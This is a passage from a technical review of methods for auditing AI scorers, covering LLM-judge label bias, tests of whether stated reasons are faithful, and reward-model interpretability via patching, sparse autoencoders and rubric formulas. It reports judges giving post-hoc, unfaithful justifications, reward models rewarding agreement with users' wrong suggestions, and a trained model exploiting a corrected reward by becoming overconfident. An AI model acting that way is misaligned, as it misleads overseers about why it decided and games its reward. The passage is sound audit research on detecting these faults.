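where the two e's are the embeddings of the explanations with and without labels. The reported drift was between 0.75 and 0.81 for every judge, which is hard to believe. By this formula, the cosine would have to be between −0.50 and −0.62, so the two explanations of the same verdict would be close to opposites. The figures may be on a different scale.

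A second measure, from 0 to 1, checks whether an explanation is closer to a description of the favoured label than to a description of the other label. It was about 0.43 for Mistral, 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama, and at most 0.10 for the others. At least for Mistral and Llama, the labels may have affected the explanations even when they didn't affect the verdict.

### Recording evidence before scoring

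Tapwal and colleagues also tested a remedy called Proof-Before-Preference:

1. The judge writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the text that supports each note. It gives no verdict yet.
2. The system locks the notes, and the judge scores each criterion from 0 to 5 using only them.
3. The system combines the scores into a verdict, and the judge justifies it by referring to the notes.

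They compared this with a simpler prompt that named the four criteria but didn't lock any evidence. These are the shares of verdicts for the summary labelled as an LLM's, with labels hidden and then with true labels:

| Judge | Criteria named in the prompt | Evidence recorded first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.7% → 68.0% | 3.4% → 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.0% → 66.0% | 3.7% → 4.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.6% → 92.0% | 9.3% → 9.0% |
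| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.8% → 86.7% | 5.8% → 6.8% |
| Zephyr-7B | 14.2% → 80.5% | 5.0% → 5.1% |

The judges were more sensitive to the labels when the criteria were named than when they were asked for a direct verdict. Recording evidence first almost eliminated the effect, and the share of verdicts that changed after a late reveal fell to between 5% and 22%.

Ties partly explain the low percentages in the right-hand column. With the labels hidden, judges that recorded evidence first called 82–94% of pairs ties, close to what the two people did. But ties can't be the whole explanation. With the criteria-only prompt, the judges also called 71–84% of pairs ties when the labels were hidden, and only 8–22% once they saw the true labels.

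The remedy also helped when the researchers padded one summary with redundant text. The padding shifted 4–11% of verdicts towards that summary with direct judging, 9–14% with named criteria, and at most 2% with evidence first. A more confident tone had a similar effect. A judge that rewards padding can easily give "detail" as its reason, which sounds legitimate.

These results are promising, but they cover one task and five small models, without confidence intervals. It is also unclear how well the method works when one output is much better than the other. Tapwal and colleagues describe stability under irrelevant cues as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation. On the forum, a judge could record the swearing as evidence of contempt and score the comment accordingly. The auditor could at least see that mistake in the notes, delete the note about swearing, and rerun the scoring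 step to see how much the score changes.

### Quoting the policy as a reason

A moderation model can also support its decision by quoting the policy. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues tested this in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (September 2026), using vision-language models, which process both text and images. The models applied a policy of 177 rules to posts from the social network Bluesky. For 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled, the researchers followed each decision with a message that asked the model for a short explanation and exact quotes from the policy.

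The quotes came after the decision, so they can't have influenced it. The follow-up message also told the model to give only a justification, not a description of its reasoning process.

The paper doesn't give a rate for how many quotes were real, relevant or consistent with the decision, but it has some evidence on each:

- **Real:** Some quotes printed in the paper differ from its copy of the policy. One attributed to Gemma 4 leaves out "rude or impolite content, including" from the middle of a rule. The model may have shortened it, or the researchers may have done so to save space. A platform can check for exact quotes with a simple text search.
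- **Relevant:** Two of the researchers compared Gemma 4's quotes with Qwen3.5's on posts where the models disagreed, and judged which model's quotes better supported its own decision. Their agreement beyond chance was only 0.25 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect. Overall, they preferred Gemma's quotes in 51% of cases.
- **Consistent:** When the two models chose the same label, they cited the rules with similar frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.82. When they chose different labels, this fell to 0.58.

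The last result shows that the quotes tend to match the decisions. The models may have used the rules to decide, or they may have decided first and then found a rule that fit.

One of the disputed posts, a vulgar insult aimed at Christ and the reader, resembles the forum comment. Gemma 4 labelled it "intolerance" and quoted a rule against religious discrimination, while Qwen3.5 labelled it "rude" and quoted a rule against crude language. Both quotes fit the post, and one of the two annotators accepted both. To find out whether either model relied on the rule it quoted, an auditor would have to change that rule and run the model again.

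### Why rationale quality measures correctness

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced a measure called Rationale Quality in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*. They gave seven LLM judges pairs of answers in which the worse one contained a planted error, such as an invented fact or a missing condition. When a judge chose the better answer, another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked whether the judge's rationale identified the error.

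On a set of hard pairs, the scores ranged from 44.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 91.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Few rationales qualified for the test, so the 95% intervals were wide, at 11–78% for Gemini and 75–100% for Haiku. The checking model seems reasonably reliable, if slightly strict. It agreed with a human annotator on 110 of 120 rationales and rejected the other ten, which the human accepted. However, the annotator could see the model's labels, which may have increased the agreement.

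This measures whether the reason is correct, not whether it is faithful, because the checker compares the rationale with the planted error and doesn't test what the judge's verdict depended on. GPT-4o-mini identified the error in 75% of qualifying rationales. But on the hard pairs it was right about 27% of the time overall and right in both orders only 14.8% of the time, so some of its correct verdicts must have depended on which answer came first. A rationale for one of those verdicts could still get full credit by naming the error. A judge that chose an answer because it was short, and said so, would be faithful but get no credit.

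An auditor could use the same pairs to test faithfulness by correcting the planted error and rerunning the judge. If the judge still preferred the other answer as often as before, the error probably didn't determine the verdict.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, instead measure correctness by how many of the human experts' reasons also appear in the judge's list. In one comparison of advertising slogans, OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the response that the expert preferred. But o3 gave three of the expert's four reasons, including a broken length limit, while o3-mini gave none of them and praised the emojis. Even the best models matched only about 40% of the experts' reasons on average.

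Wang and colleagues then trained judges with a reward that required both the right verdict and the right reasons. This raised the match with human reasons from 25% to 37%, and the judges scored 3 and 7 points higher on two benchmarks than judges trained on verdicts alone. This suggests that learning the reasons also improved the verdicts. But the training also teaches a model what reasons people expect, so an unfaithful reason could be harder to notice.

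### A test for one stated reason

An auditor can test whether a reason is faithful by removing the feature it names. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simple version, which deletes the words that a model lists as important and checks whether its prediction changes. Removing features that the reason doesn't name is also important, since an omitted influence won't show up otherwise. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a test of this kind, which edits features and checks whether explanations mention the ones whose edits change the prediction.

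For a disputed penalty, with the same controls for editing errors as before:

1. Save the original reason and mark the words in the output that it refers to. A vague reason such as "hostile tone" could cover both the insult and the swearing, so ask several people to mark the words before seeing any new scores.
2. Remove the named feature and score the output again.
3. Restore it, then remove a feature that the reason doesn't name, preferably a permitted one that might have affected the score.
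4. Restore that too, and remove something irrelevant of about the same length. If this also lifts the penalty, the scorer may be reacting to the editing.
5. Remove the named and unnamed features together.
6. Read the reasons that come with the new scores.

Here is how to read the results of steps 2 and 3. The examples assume that the scorer's reason names the insult, and they use the same four scores as before (0.90 with both features, 0.45 with only the insult, 0.30 with only the swearing, and 0.05 with neither).

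| Removing the named feature | Removing the unnamed feature | Likely finding | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts the penalty | Doesn't lift it | The reason names what the penalty depended on | Threshold 0.40 |
| Lifts the penalty | Lifts it | The reason is incomplete, because the penalty needed both | Threshold 0.60 |
| Doesn't lift it | Lifts the penalty | The reason is unfaithful | A classifier that reacts only to swearing |
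| Doesn't lift it | Doesn't lift it | Either feature was enough, or something else was | Threshold 0.25 |

If neither edit lifts the penalty, removing both features (step 5) can help show why. At a threshold of 0.25, this lowers the score to 0.05 and lifts the flag. The insult and the swearing were each enough to trigger it, so the reason is correct but incomplete because it leaves out the swearing. If the penalty remains after step 5, something else in the output was enough to cause it. With a judge that responds unreliably to edits, like the small model in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, a penalty that remains is weak evidence against the reason.

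The size of the recovery also matters. At a threshold of 0.40, the reason passes, but the developers don't learn from it that the swearing also raises the score.

Step 6 comes from *EDCT-Bench*, in which Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026) edit the part of an image that a model's explanation cites and then ask the same question again. The answer doesn't always have to change. A model that identifies a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen can still recognise the car without headlights, but its new explanation shouldn't mention them. The best of six models gave an answer and explanation that were both consistent with the edited image in 60% of cases, and the worst did so in 44%. On the forum, if the classifier still cites contempt for a nationality after the auditor has removed the insult, its reason doesn't fit the edited comment.

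### What a passed test leaves open

A passed test covers only the features that the auditor removed. Ding and colleagues treat a failure as evidence of unfaithfulness, but a pass means only that the test detected no inconsistency. The forum comment might also contain slang that raises the score, and the auditor wouldn't know without testing it.

The test also doesn't confirm the cited rule, which the auditor has to check separately by changing it.

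Even when the classifier names the right feature and rule, it may have guessed them. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) examines whether a known cause of an answer actually influences the computation that produces the explanation, whether or not the explanation names it. Editing the comment can't settle that, because the insult is the obvious violation and a second model that never saw the score would probably name it too. An auditor can test this by giving another model only the comment, the rules and the decision, and asking it for the reason. If the answers nearly always match, the classifier's reasons add little to what an outsider could infer, and they may be wrong in the cases where a permitted feature changed the decision.

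*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations do contain useful information about their behaviour. It asks other models to predict how a model will respond to altered inputs, with and without its explanation, and calculates

$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{with explanation}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{without explanation}}$$

A platform could measure this gain on its own comments to decide whether to show members the classifier's reasons. But the gain is an average over many inputs, so checking the reason for a disputed penalty would still require edits to the penalized comment.

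## Looking inside a reward model for the source of a penalty

An auditor can edit a reply to find out which of its features a reward model's score depends on, but the edits don't show how the model turned those features into a score. An auditor with a copy of the model can also record the numbers it computes along the way. This works better with reward models than with LLM judges, because most reward models end in a weighted sum that produces a single number.

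### Splitting the score by layer

Developers usually make a reward model from a language model by replacing the part that predicts the next word with one that produces the reward. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then adds two vectors to it, one from the attention sublayer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and one from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. The total at the last token after the last layer is called the final hidden state. The model multiplies each number in this state by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get the reward.

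Since the final hidden state is a sum of vectors, the reward is also a sum. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, which describes a software library for examining reward models, splits it as follows:

$$r = w^\top h_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\left(w^\top a_\ell + w^\top m_\ell\right) + b$$

Here h_embed is the starting vector, a_ℓ and m_ℓ are the vectors that the attention and the MLP add in layer ℓ, L is the number of layers, w holds the readout weights and b is a constant. A model with 32 layers has 65 contributions plus the constant.

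Take an invented model with two layers, vectors of two numbers, and readout weights of 2 and −1. If the MLP in layer 2 adds the vector (−0.4, 1.1), its contribution is 2 × (−0.4) − 1.1 = −1.9. Suppose this happens with a chatbot reply that both swears and demeans a nationality. The full split, next to that of a clean reply, might be:

| Part | Clean reply | Disputed reply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
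| Starting vector | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Layer 1 attention | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Layer 1 MLP | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Layer 2 attention | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Layer 2 MLP | 0.6 | −1.9 | −2.5 |
| Reward | 2.0 | −2.0 | −4.0 |

The MLP in layer 2 contributes 2.5 of the 4 points. Real models also tend to concentrate the difference near the end of the network. Nadaf tested two open reward models and found that the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs of replies, whether the pairs concerned helpfulness, safety or correctness.

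Most real models also rescale the hidden state just before the readout by a factor that depends on the reply. An auditor can keep the split exact for one reply by applying that reply's factor to every contribution. Nadaf's library instead treats the rescaling as part of the weights, so its contributions are on a slightly different scale from the actual reward.

### Why an exact split doesn't show the cause

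A part of the model can be essential to a penalty even if it contributes nothing to it directly. In the invented model, the attention in layer 1 might detect the insult and add the vector (1, 2), whose direct contribution to the reward is 2 × 1 − 2 = 0. But the MLP in layer 2 may lower the reward when that vector is present, so the penalty would disappear if the attention didn't add it. An auditor who looked only at the split would attribute the whole effect to layer 2.

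To test for dependence, researchers use activation patching, which swaps values between two runs of the model:

1. Run the model on both replies and record the output of every attention sublayer and MLP.
2. Run it again on the preferred reply, but replace one part's output with the output recorded for the other reply.
3. Measure how far the reward falls, then repeat for the next part.

Swapping a part's output from the penalised reply into the preferred one shows whether the preferred reply's lead depends on that part. The reverse swap shows whether that part alone is enough to remove the penalty. Ablation, a simpler alternative, sets a part's output to zero. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for finding and changing what happens inside language models, calls such interventions the gold standard for locating causes but notes that they need a lot of computing.

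Nadaf compared the two approaches on Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and on ArmoRM, which combines 19 separate quality scores. For each pair of replies, Nadaf ranked the 64 attention sublayers and MLPs twice, by the size of their contribution and by the size of their patching effect. The table gives the rank correlation between the two rankings.

| Pair tested | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
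| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Each correlation comes from a single pair of replies, so the results show that contributions can be a poor guide to patching effects, but not how often they are. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, for example, the last MLP had the largest contribution, at 5.60, but almost no patching effect. The first MLP had the largest patching effect, at 30.31.

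Nadaf attributes this to redundancy: other parts of the model compensate when a late MLP changes. Redundancy is common in these networks. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites findings that most attention heads, the units that make up an attention sublayer, can be removed without catastrophic loss. But redundancy can't explain the result for the last MLP, because only the rescaling and the readout come after it. Swapping that MLP's output at the last token should change the reward by roughly the difference between the original output's contribution and the replacement's.

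A more likely explanation is how the library handles replies of different lengths. It copies values position by position until the shorter text ends. If the preferred reply is longer, the copying stops before its last token, which the model uses to compute the reward. A swap in the last MLP then has no effect, while swaps in early layers still do, because later attention carries the changes to the last token. The early effects may also be inflated. The average reward gap within the helpfulness pairs was 6.4 points, so an effect of 30 suggests that mixing values from two texts put the model in a state that no real text would produce.

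For a disputed penalty, an auditor can avoid much of this by patching between the original reply and a minimally edited version with the same number of tokens. Replacing a demeaning word with a neutral one that has as many tokens keeps every position aligned.

### Splitting the score by feature

Even a reliable patching result only identifies a part of the model. To find out whether that part was responding to swearing or to contempt, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that breaks the model's hidden vectors down into recognisable patterns.

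An SAE typically has 8 or 16 times as many features as the vector has numbers. Its encoder gives each feature a strength and sets all but a few to zero. Its decoder multiplies each feature's fixed direction by that feature's strength and adds up the results to approximate the original vector. Training makes the approximation as close as possible. Because the SAE can use only a few features at a time, many features come to represent a recognisable pattern, such as computer code or refusals. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, usually with an LLM's help.

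If f_i is the strength of feature i and d_i is its direction, then

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i + c, \qquad r \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w^\top d_i) + \text{constant}$$

where c is a fixed vector. A feature's contribution to the reward is its strength multiplied by $w^\top d_i$, which is the same for every reply. Suppose the disputed reply activates a "swearing" feature with strength 3 and a "contempt for a group" feature with strength 5, and the readout gives them −0.4 and −0.5 per unit. They contribute −1.2 and −2.5, which leaves 0.3 of the 4-point penalty unexplained.

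The unexplained 0.3 can affect whether the swearing accounts for a loss. Suppose the disputed reply scored −2.0 and lost to another that scored −0.6. Switching off the swearing feature would raise the disputed reply's score to −0.8, and it would still lose. But if the unexplained 0.3 also came from the swearing, removing that as well would raise the score to −0.5, enough to win.

This formula works only for features taken from the final hidden state. For an earlier layer, the auditor has to switch the feature off and run the rest of the model. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *SteerRM* that replacing a hidden vector in the first ten layers with the SAE's approximation changed the reward by about 0.65 to 1.14 points, even with no feature switched off. The changes in later layers were less predictable. An auditor should therefore compare two runs that both use the approximation, one with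 the feature on and one with it off.

Another option is to train the SAE to preserve the reward. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, add a second term to the usual training objective:

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda\,(w^\top h - w^\top \hat h)^2$$

Here ĥ is the approximation, and λ sets how much an error in the reward counts compared with an error elsewhere in the vector.

Early work in 2024 on a reward model with about 7 billion parameters found that features often explained only part of a difference in reward. Switching off two features closed most of the gap for repetitive replies, but switching off the five most relevant features did not close the gap for replies containing web addresses.

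### How well the features hold up in tests

Some studies test whether features track the right content, and others whether they change the score. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, did the former with two small reward models trained on about 102,000 comparisons, mostly about safety. They scored each feature by how much more active it was in preferred responses than in rejected ones:

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

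Here h⁺ and h⁻ are the feature's total activity in the preferred and rejected responses, and C is a constant that stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated the top features for relevance to safety, and 32 received the highest rating. On a separate sample of 500 features, its ratings exactly matched human ratings more than 80% of the time.

To test the 32 features, Shi and colleagues used them to find the training pairs that taught safety most strongly, reversed the labels on the top 5% of pairs, and trained a new reward model. The smaller model's safety score fell from 92.3 to 71.8, while its chat score rose from 89.4 to 91.3. When they reversed a random 5% instead, the safety score was 92.8. The features clearly pick out safety-related training data, but this doesn't show that any of them lowered the score of a particular reply.

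For example, the top-ranked feature scored +0.59, which means it was more active in preferred responses, even though GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. An auditor going by that description might expect the feature to lower the reward. Perhaps it is also active on refusals that name the harm.

To test the effect on scores directly, Sun and colleagues generated 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one with Markdown formatting and one without. They chose the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting and switched them off in six reward models. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points on average when the wrong answer had the better formatting, fell by 5.1 when the right answer had it, and fell by only 1.0 when the formatting was equal. We would expect this pattern if the features carried a preference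 for formatting and little else.

Features chosen on one model did not always work in another. When Sun and colleagues chose features on a Skywork model and switched them off in a Tulu model, accuracy on comparisons where the right answer was better formatted fell from 91.9% to 54.2%. It fell only to 86.4% when they chose the features on the Tulu model. An auditor should therefore choose and test features on the model that produced the penalty.

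Developers can also build the reward model on SAE features. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes SARM, whose reward is exactly a weighted sum of these features. Its largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of agreement with human preferences, compared with 71.8 for a larger conventional model from the Skywork family. Because the sum is the last step, setting a feature to zero changes the reward by exactly that feature's contribution. This still doesn't show which words activated the feature. The model in *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) passes 256 SAE-based measurements through a small neural network, so its score doesn't split exactly by feature.

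Beigi and colleagues offer a way to study a reward model that the auditor can't open. They sample replies from a chatbot before and after training with that reward model, then train a new reward model to tell the two sets apart. In tests where they knew the original rewards, the new rewards had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with them. That is close enough to look for general tendencies in the original model's scoring, but the two models could easily score one disputed reply differently without the auditor noticing. The method also needs roughly 100 to 500 known examples of the fault, so it is better at confirming a suspicion than at finding an unexpected cause.

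### Removing a concept direction

A simpler method does without an SAE. The auditor collects texts with and without a feature, averages the hidden vectors of each group, and subtracts one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a concept direction p. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, then remove the part of the final hidden state that lies along it:

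$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

Since the readout is a weighted sum, removing the direction $p$ from the hidden state $h$ changes the reward by $-(p^\top h)(w^\top p)$, where $w$ is the vector of readout weights. If a reply's hidden state has 3 units of a swearing direction and the readout gives −0.4 per unit, removing the direction raises the reward by 1.2.

They tried this on five reward models. All five penalised hedging, which is often permitted. Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty, and removing the hedging direction reduced this penalty in every model. In the oldest model, removing a length direction cut the correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 barely changed, falling from 70.1% to 69.3%.

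The method failed for agreement with the user. In 24% to 63% of cases, the models chose a user's wrong suggestion over an answer they otherwise ranked first. Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with correct suggestions or causing other problems. Swearing and contempt could be similarly hard to separate. To check, an auditor can remove the swearing direction from replies that are contemptuous but polite. If their rewards rise as well, the direction isn't specific to swearing.

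Sun and colleagues also tried average differences, but accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%, and guessing would give 50%. They concluded that an SAE is necessary. However, they subtracted the full difference from every response, even those with no formatting, whereas Fein and colleagues removed only as much of the direction as each response contained. The result from Sun and colleagues is therefore evidence against subtracting the same amount from every response, not against concept directions in general.

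A direction's name can also mislead. Nadaf found directions for "confidence" and "hedging" in the Skywork model, and adding either one raised the reward, although they should be near opposites. Nadaf also reports that the reward rose linearly with the amount of a direction added. At the final layer, the library's default, the weighted sum makes this almost automatic, so it isn't separate evidence that the model uses the concept.

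Developers who find an unwanted direction may want to remove it permanently. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) warn that subtracting a feature's estimated share of the reward removes a statistical association, which may differ from the feature's causal effect. A model trained with the corrected reward may also exploit something else. When they penalised length during training, responses became shorter, but the model became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. A corrected reward model therefore needs testing on the outputs of a model trained with it, as well as on the original comparisons.

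### Why a feature is not a rule

Since reward models usually learn without written rules, nothing guarantees that their features will match the rules one to one.

One rule may correspond to many features. Beigi and colleagues found 22 features behind a reward for excessive length, including groups for restating a point and for adding unnecessary caveats. Another 19 were behind excessive refusals. A rule against demeaning people for their nationality could similarly involve separate features for slurs, stereotypes and comparisons with animals. Switching off one feature might barely change the penalty even if the demeaning content caused all of it, so the auditor has to test the group together.

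One feature may also respond to text that falls under several rules. Zhang and colleagues describe a reward-lowering feature that GPT-4o labelled derogatory and offensive. Texts that activated it included a joke about an American, a Brit and a German in a bar, advice on keeping a low profile under false names, and a flippant remark about dying. A platform might forbid one of these, allow another, and cover the third under a separate rule. If this feature accounts for most of a penalty, the auditor can't tell which rule, if any, the reply broke.

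Labels also often overstate what a feature detects. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o-mini described a feature as marking sections that highlight key attributes, but the common element in the sample texts was the pair of asterisks that Markdown uses for bold. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) similarly reports that features that seemed to separate good reasoning from bad mostly tracked whether the response contained a complete, well-formed answer.

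An auditor can test a feature labeled "swearing" with four kinds of reply: swearing without contempt, contempt without swearing, both, and neither. If contempt without swearing also activates the feature, the auditor can't attribute the feature's share of the penalty to swearing alone.

### When it is worth looking inside

All the direct methods need the model's weights, so an outside auditor can't use them on a scorer available only through an API. They also take more work than editing the text. On one A100 GPU, Nadaf's library took about 10 seconds to calculate the contributions for a pair of replies in an 8-billion-parameter model, and about 30 minutes to patch all 64 parts. Training an SAE took 8 to 24 hours per layer. Public SAEs exist for some Llama and Gemma models, but they may fit a reward model's later layers poorly, as Sun and colleagues found.

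For most disputed penalties, it is better to start by editing the text. An edit can test whether the swearing or the insult caused the penalty without anyone interpreting the model's features. Looking inside the model is most useful when the auditor doesn't know what to edit. If the features that lower the score most include one for slang, the auditor can remove the slang and score the reply again.

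Looking inside the model can also help when no clean edit exists, as when a single slur is both the swearing and the insult. If the model has separate features for swearing and insults, and they pass the four-reply test, the auditor can switch off the swearing feature without changing the words. Comparing the active features before and after an ordinary edit can reveal whether the edit accidentally changed something else, such as making the tone friendlier.

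The two methods sometimes disagree. Suppose the swearing feature contributes −1.2, but deleting a purely emphatic swear word raises the reward by only 0.2. The feature may also be responding to the insult, or another part of the model may be offsetting the change. The auditor should check whether the feature is still active after the edit. If it is, something other than the swear word is activating it, and the auditor should not report the −1.2 as a penalty for swearing.

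## Building scorers whose penalties can be traced

Developers can save auditors much of this work by building a scorer that records how it reached each penalty. Such a scorer gives a separate verdict on each criterion, combines the verdicts with a fixed formula, and logs the verdicts and the formula, along with the weights and the threshold.

Autorubric, the framework by Rao and Callison-Burch, works this way and also requires the judge to write a reason for every verdict. OpenAI's rule-based rewards (2024) are an earlier example, which Chen and colleagues class as atomic (yes-or-no) in their survey of rubrics. A developer can extend the log by having the judge record its evidence before it scores, as in Proof-Before-Preference.

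When a fixed formula combines the verdicts, they account for the total. RiceChem is a set of 1,240 chemistry exam answers that teaching assistants marked against yes-or-no criteria. The data didn't include the criteria's weights, so Rao and Callison-Burch estimated them by regression. For three of the four questions, R² was at least 0.985, much higher than the R² Feuer and colleagues found for LLM judges that chose their own overall verdicts.

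The verdicts can still be wrong. Gemini 3 Flash, given no examples, agreed with the human markers on 78.0% of the RiceChem verdicts. If its errors were independent, it would get all seven verdicts right on about 18% of answers to a question with seven criteria. The log would still show how each total was calculated, but most totals would include at least one wrong verdict.

A log also has to identify penalties that no rule caused. Autorubric lets a judge answer that it can't assess a criterion, and the developer decides how the program handles that answer. Suppose a reply meets two of three equally weighted criteria and the judge can't assess the third. The reply scores 1.00 if the program skips the third criterion and 0.67 if the program counts it as zero. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system that gives a reward of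 zero when the program can't read the judge's output. If the log contained only totals, the 0.67 and the zero reward would both look like the result of rule violations.

### Sums, vetoes and ordered rules

The formula affects what anyone can truthfully say about a penalty. Suppose a company checks its chatbot's replies against three criteria: respect (the reply doesn't demean a nationality), accuracy, and brevity. One reply is accurate but too long, and it demeans a nationality. The company could combine the verdicts in three ways:

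- **Weighted sum:** respect is worth 0.40, and accuracy and brevity are worth 0.30 each. The company accepts replies that score at least 0.60.
- **Veto:** the same sum, except that any reply that fails on respect scores 0.
- **Ordered rules:** the program checks respect, then accuracy, then brevity, and rejects the reply at the first failure.

| Formula | Original reply | Without the remark | Shortened, with the remark | Finding |
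|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.30, rejected | 0.70, accepted | 0.60, accepted | The rejection needed both faults |
| Veto | 0, rejected | 0.70, accepted | 0, rejected | The remark alone accounts for it |
| Ordered rules | Rejected for respect | Rejected for brevity | Rejected for respect | Either fault was enough |

The verdicts on the original reply are the same in every row, but the company would have to give a different explanation for each formula.

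A weighted sum makes the score easy to divide among the rules. The remark always subtracts 0.40 and the length always subtracts 0.30, so there is no interaction to divide, provided the program doesn't cut the total off at zero. But good qualities can make up for a serious violation. Here, a short, accurate reply that demeans a nationality scores 0.60 and passes.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) treats weights as claims about importance that developers can test. One of its measures, failure score retention, is the largest share of the score a response can keep after failing one core criterion and meeting all the others. If respect is the only core criterion, the company's rubric has a retention of 0.60, exactly the pass mark. Another measure checks whether the weights rank the criteria in the same order of importance as a panel of experts does.

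A veto avoids this problem, but the final score of 0 doesn't show that the reply was also too long. If the company added a veto for accuracy, a reply that triggered both vetoes would still score 0 after only one fault was fixed. *Interlock* (2026), which scores AI agents on long tasks, uses a more limited veto. It sorts the criteria into groups, and failing an essential criterion sets only that group's score to zero.

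Checking rules in order and stopping at the first failure gives each rejection a single reason, which is convenient for notices to users. But if a reply contains a prohibited remark and is also too long, a user who removes only the remark will get a second rejection for length. The program can prevent this by running the remaining checks after the first failure and reporting every violation.

A veto usually fits the policy best for rules that forbid something outright, while a sum suits qualities that the company is willing to trade off against each other better. The program can apply either one to the recorded verdicts, much as PolicyShiftGuard's program applies written policies to recorded facts about an image.

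### When one failure makes another meaningless

These formulas treat the criteria as separate, but some criteria make sense only if the reply meets another. Suppose a medical rubric has three equally weighted criteria: the reply names the right drug, gives the correct dose for it, and explains when to reduce the dose. A reply names the wrong drug but gives accurate dosing advice for that drug.

A judge that reads the last two criteria literally might mark them as met, giving the reply a score of 0.67 even though following its advice could harm someone. Another judge might mark all three as unmet because none of the advice applies to the right drug. The log would then show three failures, and a developer might look for three mistakes when there was only one.

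*Interlock* deals with the first problem by cancelling credit that depends on a failed criterion:

$$\widetilde m_i = m_i \prod_{j \in D_i} \widetilde m_j$$

Here $m_i$ is the judge's verdict on criterion i (1 for met, 0 for unmet), $D_i$ is the set of criteria it depends on, and $\widetilde m_i$ is the credit counted for it. If the judge's verdicts are 0, 1 and 1, and the two dosing criteria depend on the first, the credits are 0, 0 and 0. If the reply had named the right drug and dosed it correctly, it would have scored 1. The wrong drug therefore accounts for the loss of the whole point, whereas under a flat sum it would account for only a third of a point.

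For this to work, the log has to keep the original verdicts as well as the adjusted credits. The verdicts show that the judge found only one fault, and the credits show how much that fault lowered the score. The judge also needs instructions to assess the dosing advice for the drug the reply actually names. Otherwise it may apply the dependency itself, and the log will again show three failures. The dependencies also can't form a loop, because the formula would then have no starting point.

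*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) adds a second kind of dependency, in which one criterion determines whether another applies. For example, a disclaimer about medical uncertainty matters more when the reply gives advice that someone could act on. A flat rubric might penalise a reply for leaving out the disclaimer even if it gave no such advice. The paper allows a core requirement to be a prerequisite for an optional extra, but not the reverse.

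### Reward models with several objectives

Reward models can have separate scores too. ArmoRM scores each response on 19 objectives and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt:

$$r(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\, s_k(x, y)$$

where x is the prompt, y is the response, $s_k$ is the score on objective k and $g_k$ is its weight.

The weights belong in the log because they affect how much of a penalty each objective accounts for. Suppose a simpler model has two objectives, safety and helpfulness, and a reply scores 2 points lower than a polite version on safety and 1 point lower on helpfulness. If a medical prompt gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the penalty is 1.6 points, and safety accounts for 75% of it. If a request for a joke gives weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the penalty is 1.1 points, and safety accounts for only 18%. An auditor who edits the prompt may therefore change the weights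 as well as the scores, so editing only the reply is safer.

The sum shows how much each objective contributed but not what the objective measures. A model learns its safety score from examples, just as an ordinary reward model learns its single score. If swearing and threats often occurred together in those examples, a harmless swear word could lower the safety score. The log would then correctly attribute 75% of the penalty to the safety score, even though the reply was safe. The auditor still has to remove the swear word and check whether the safety score recovers.

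### Training on pairs that differ in one attribute

Another approach is to change the training data so that a reward model learns to respond to the right features. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, do this with a method called CROME:

1. An LLM reads each prompt and lists the attributes that should matter in an answer, such as accuracy.
2. The LLM rewrites an answer to make one attribute better or worse and leave the rest alone. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.
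3. The researchers also match pairs of answers with an unrelated question and label them as ties. Neither answer is relevant any more, so the reward model learns to ignore differences in style and length.
4. They keep only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model finds difficult or gets wrong.

For a tie, the training loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

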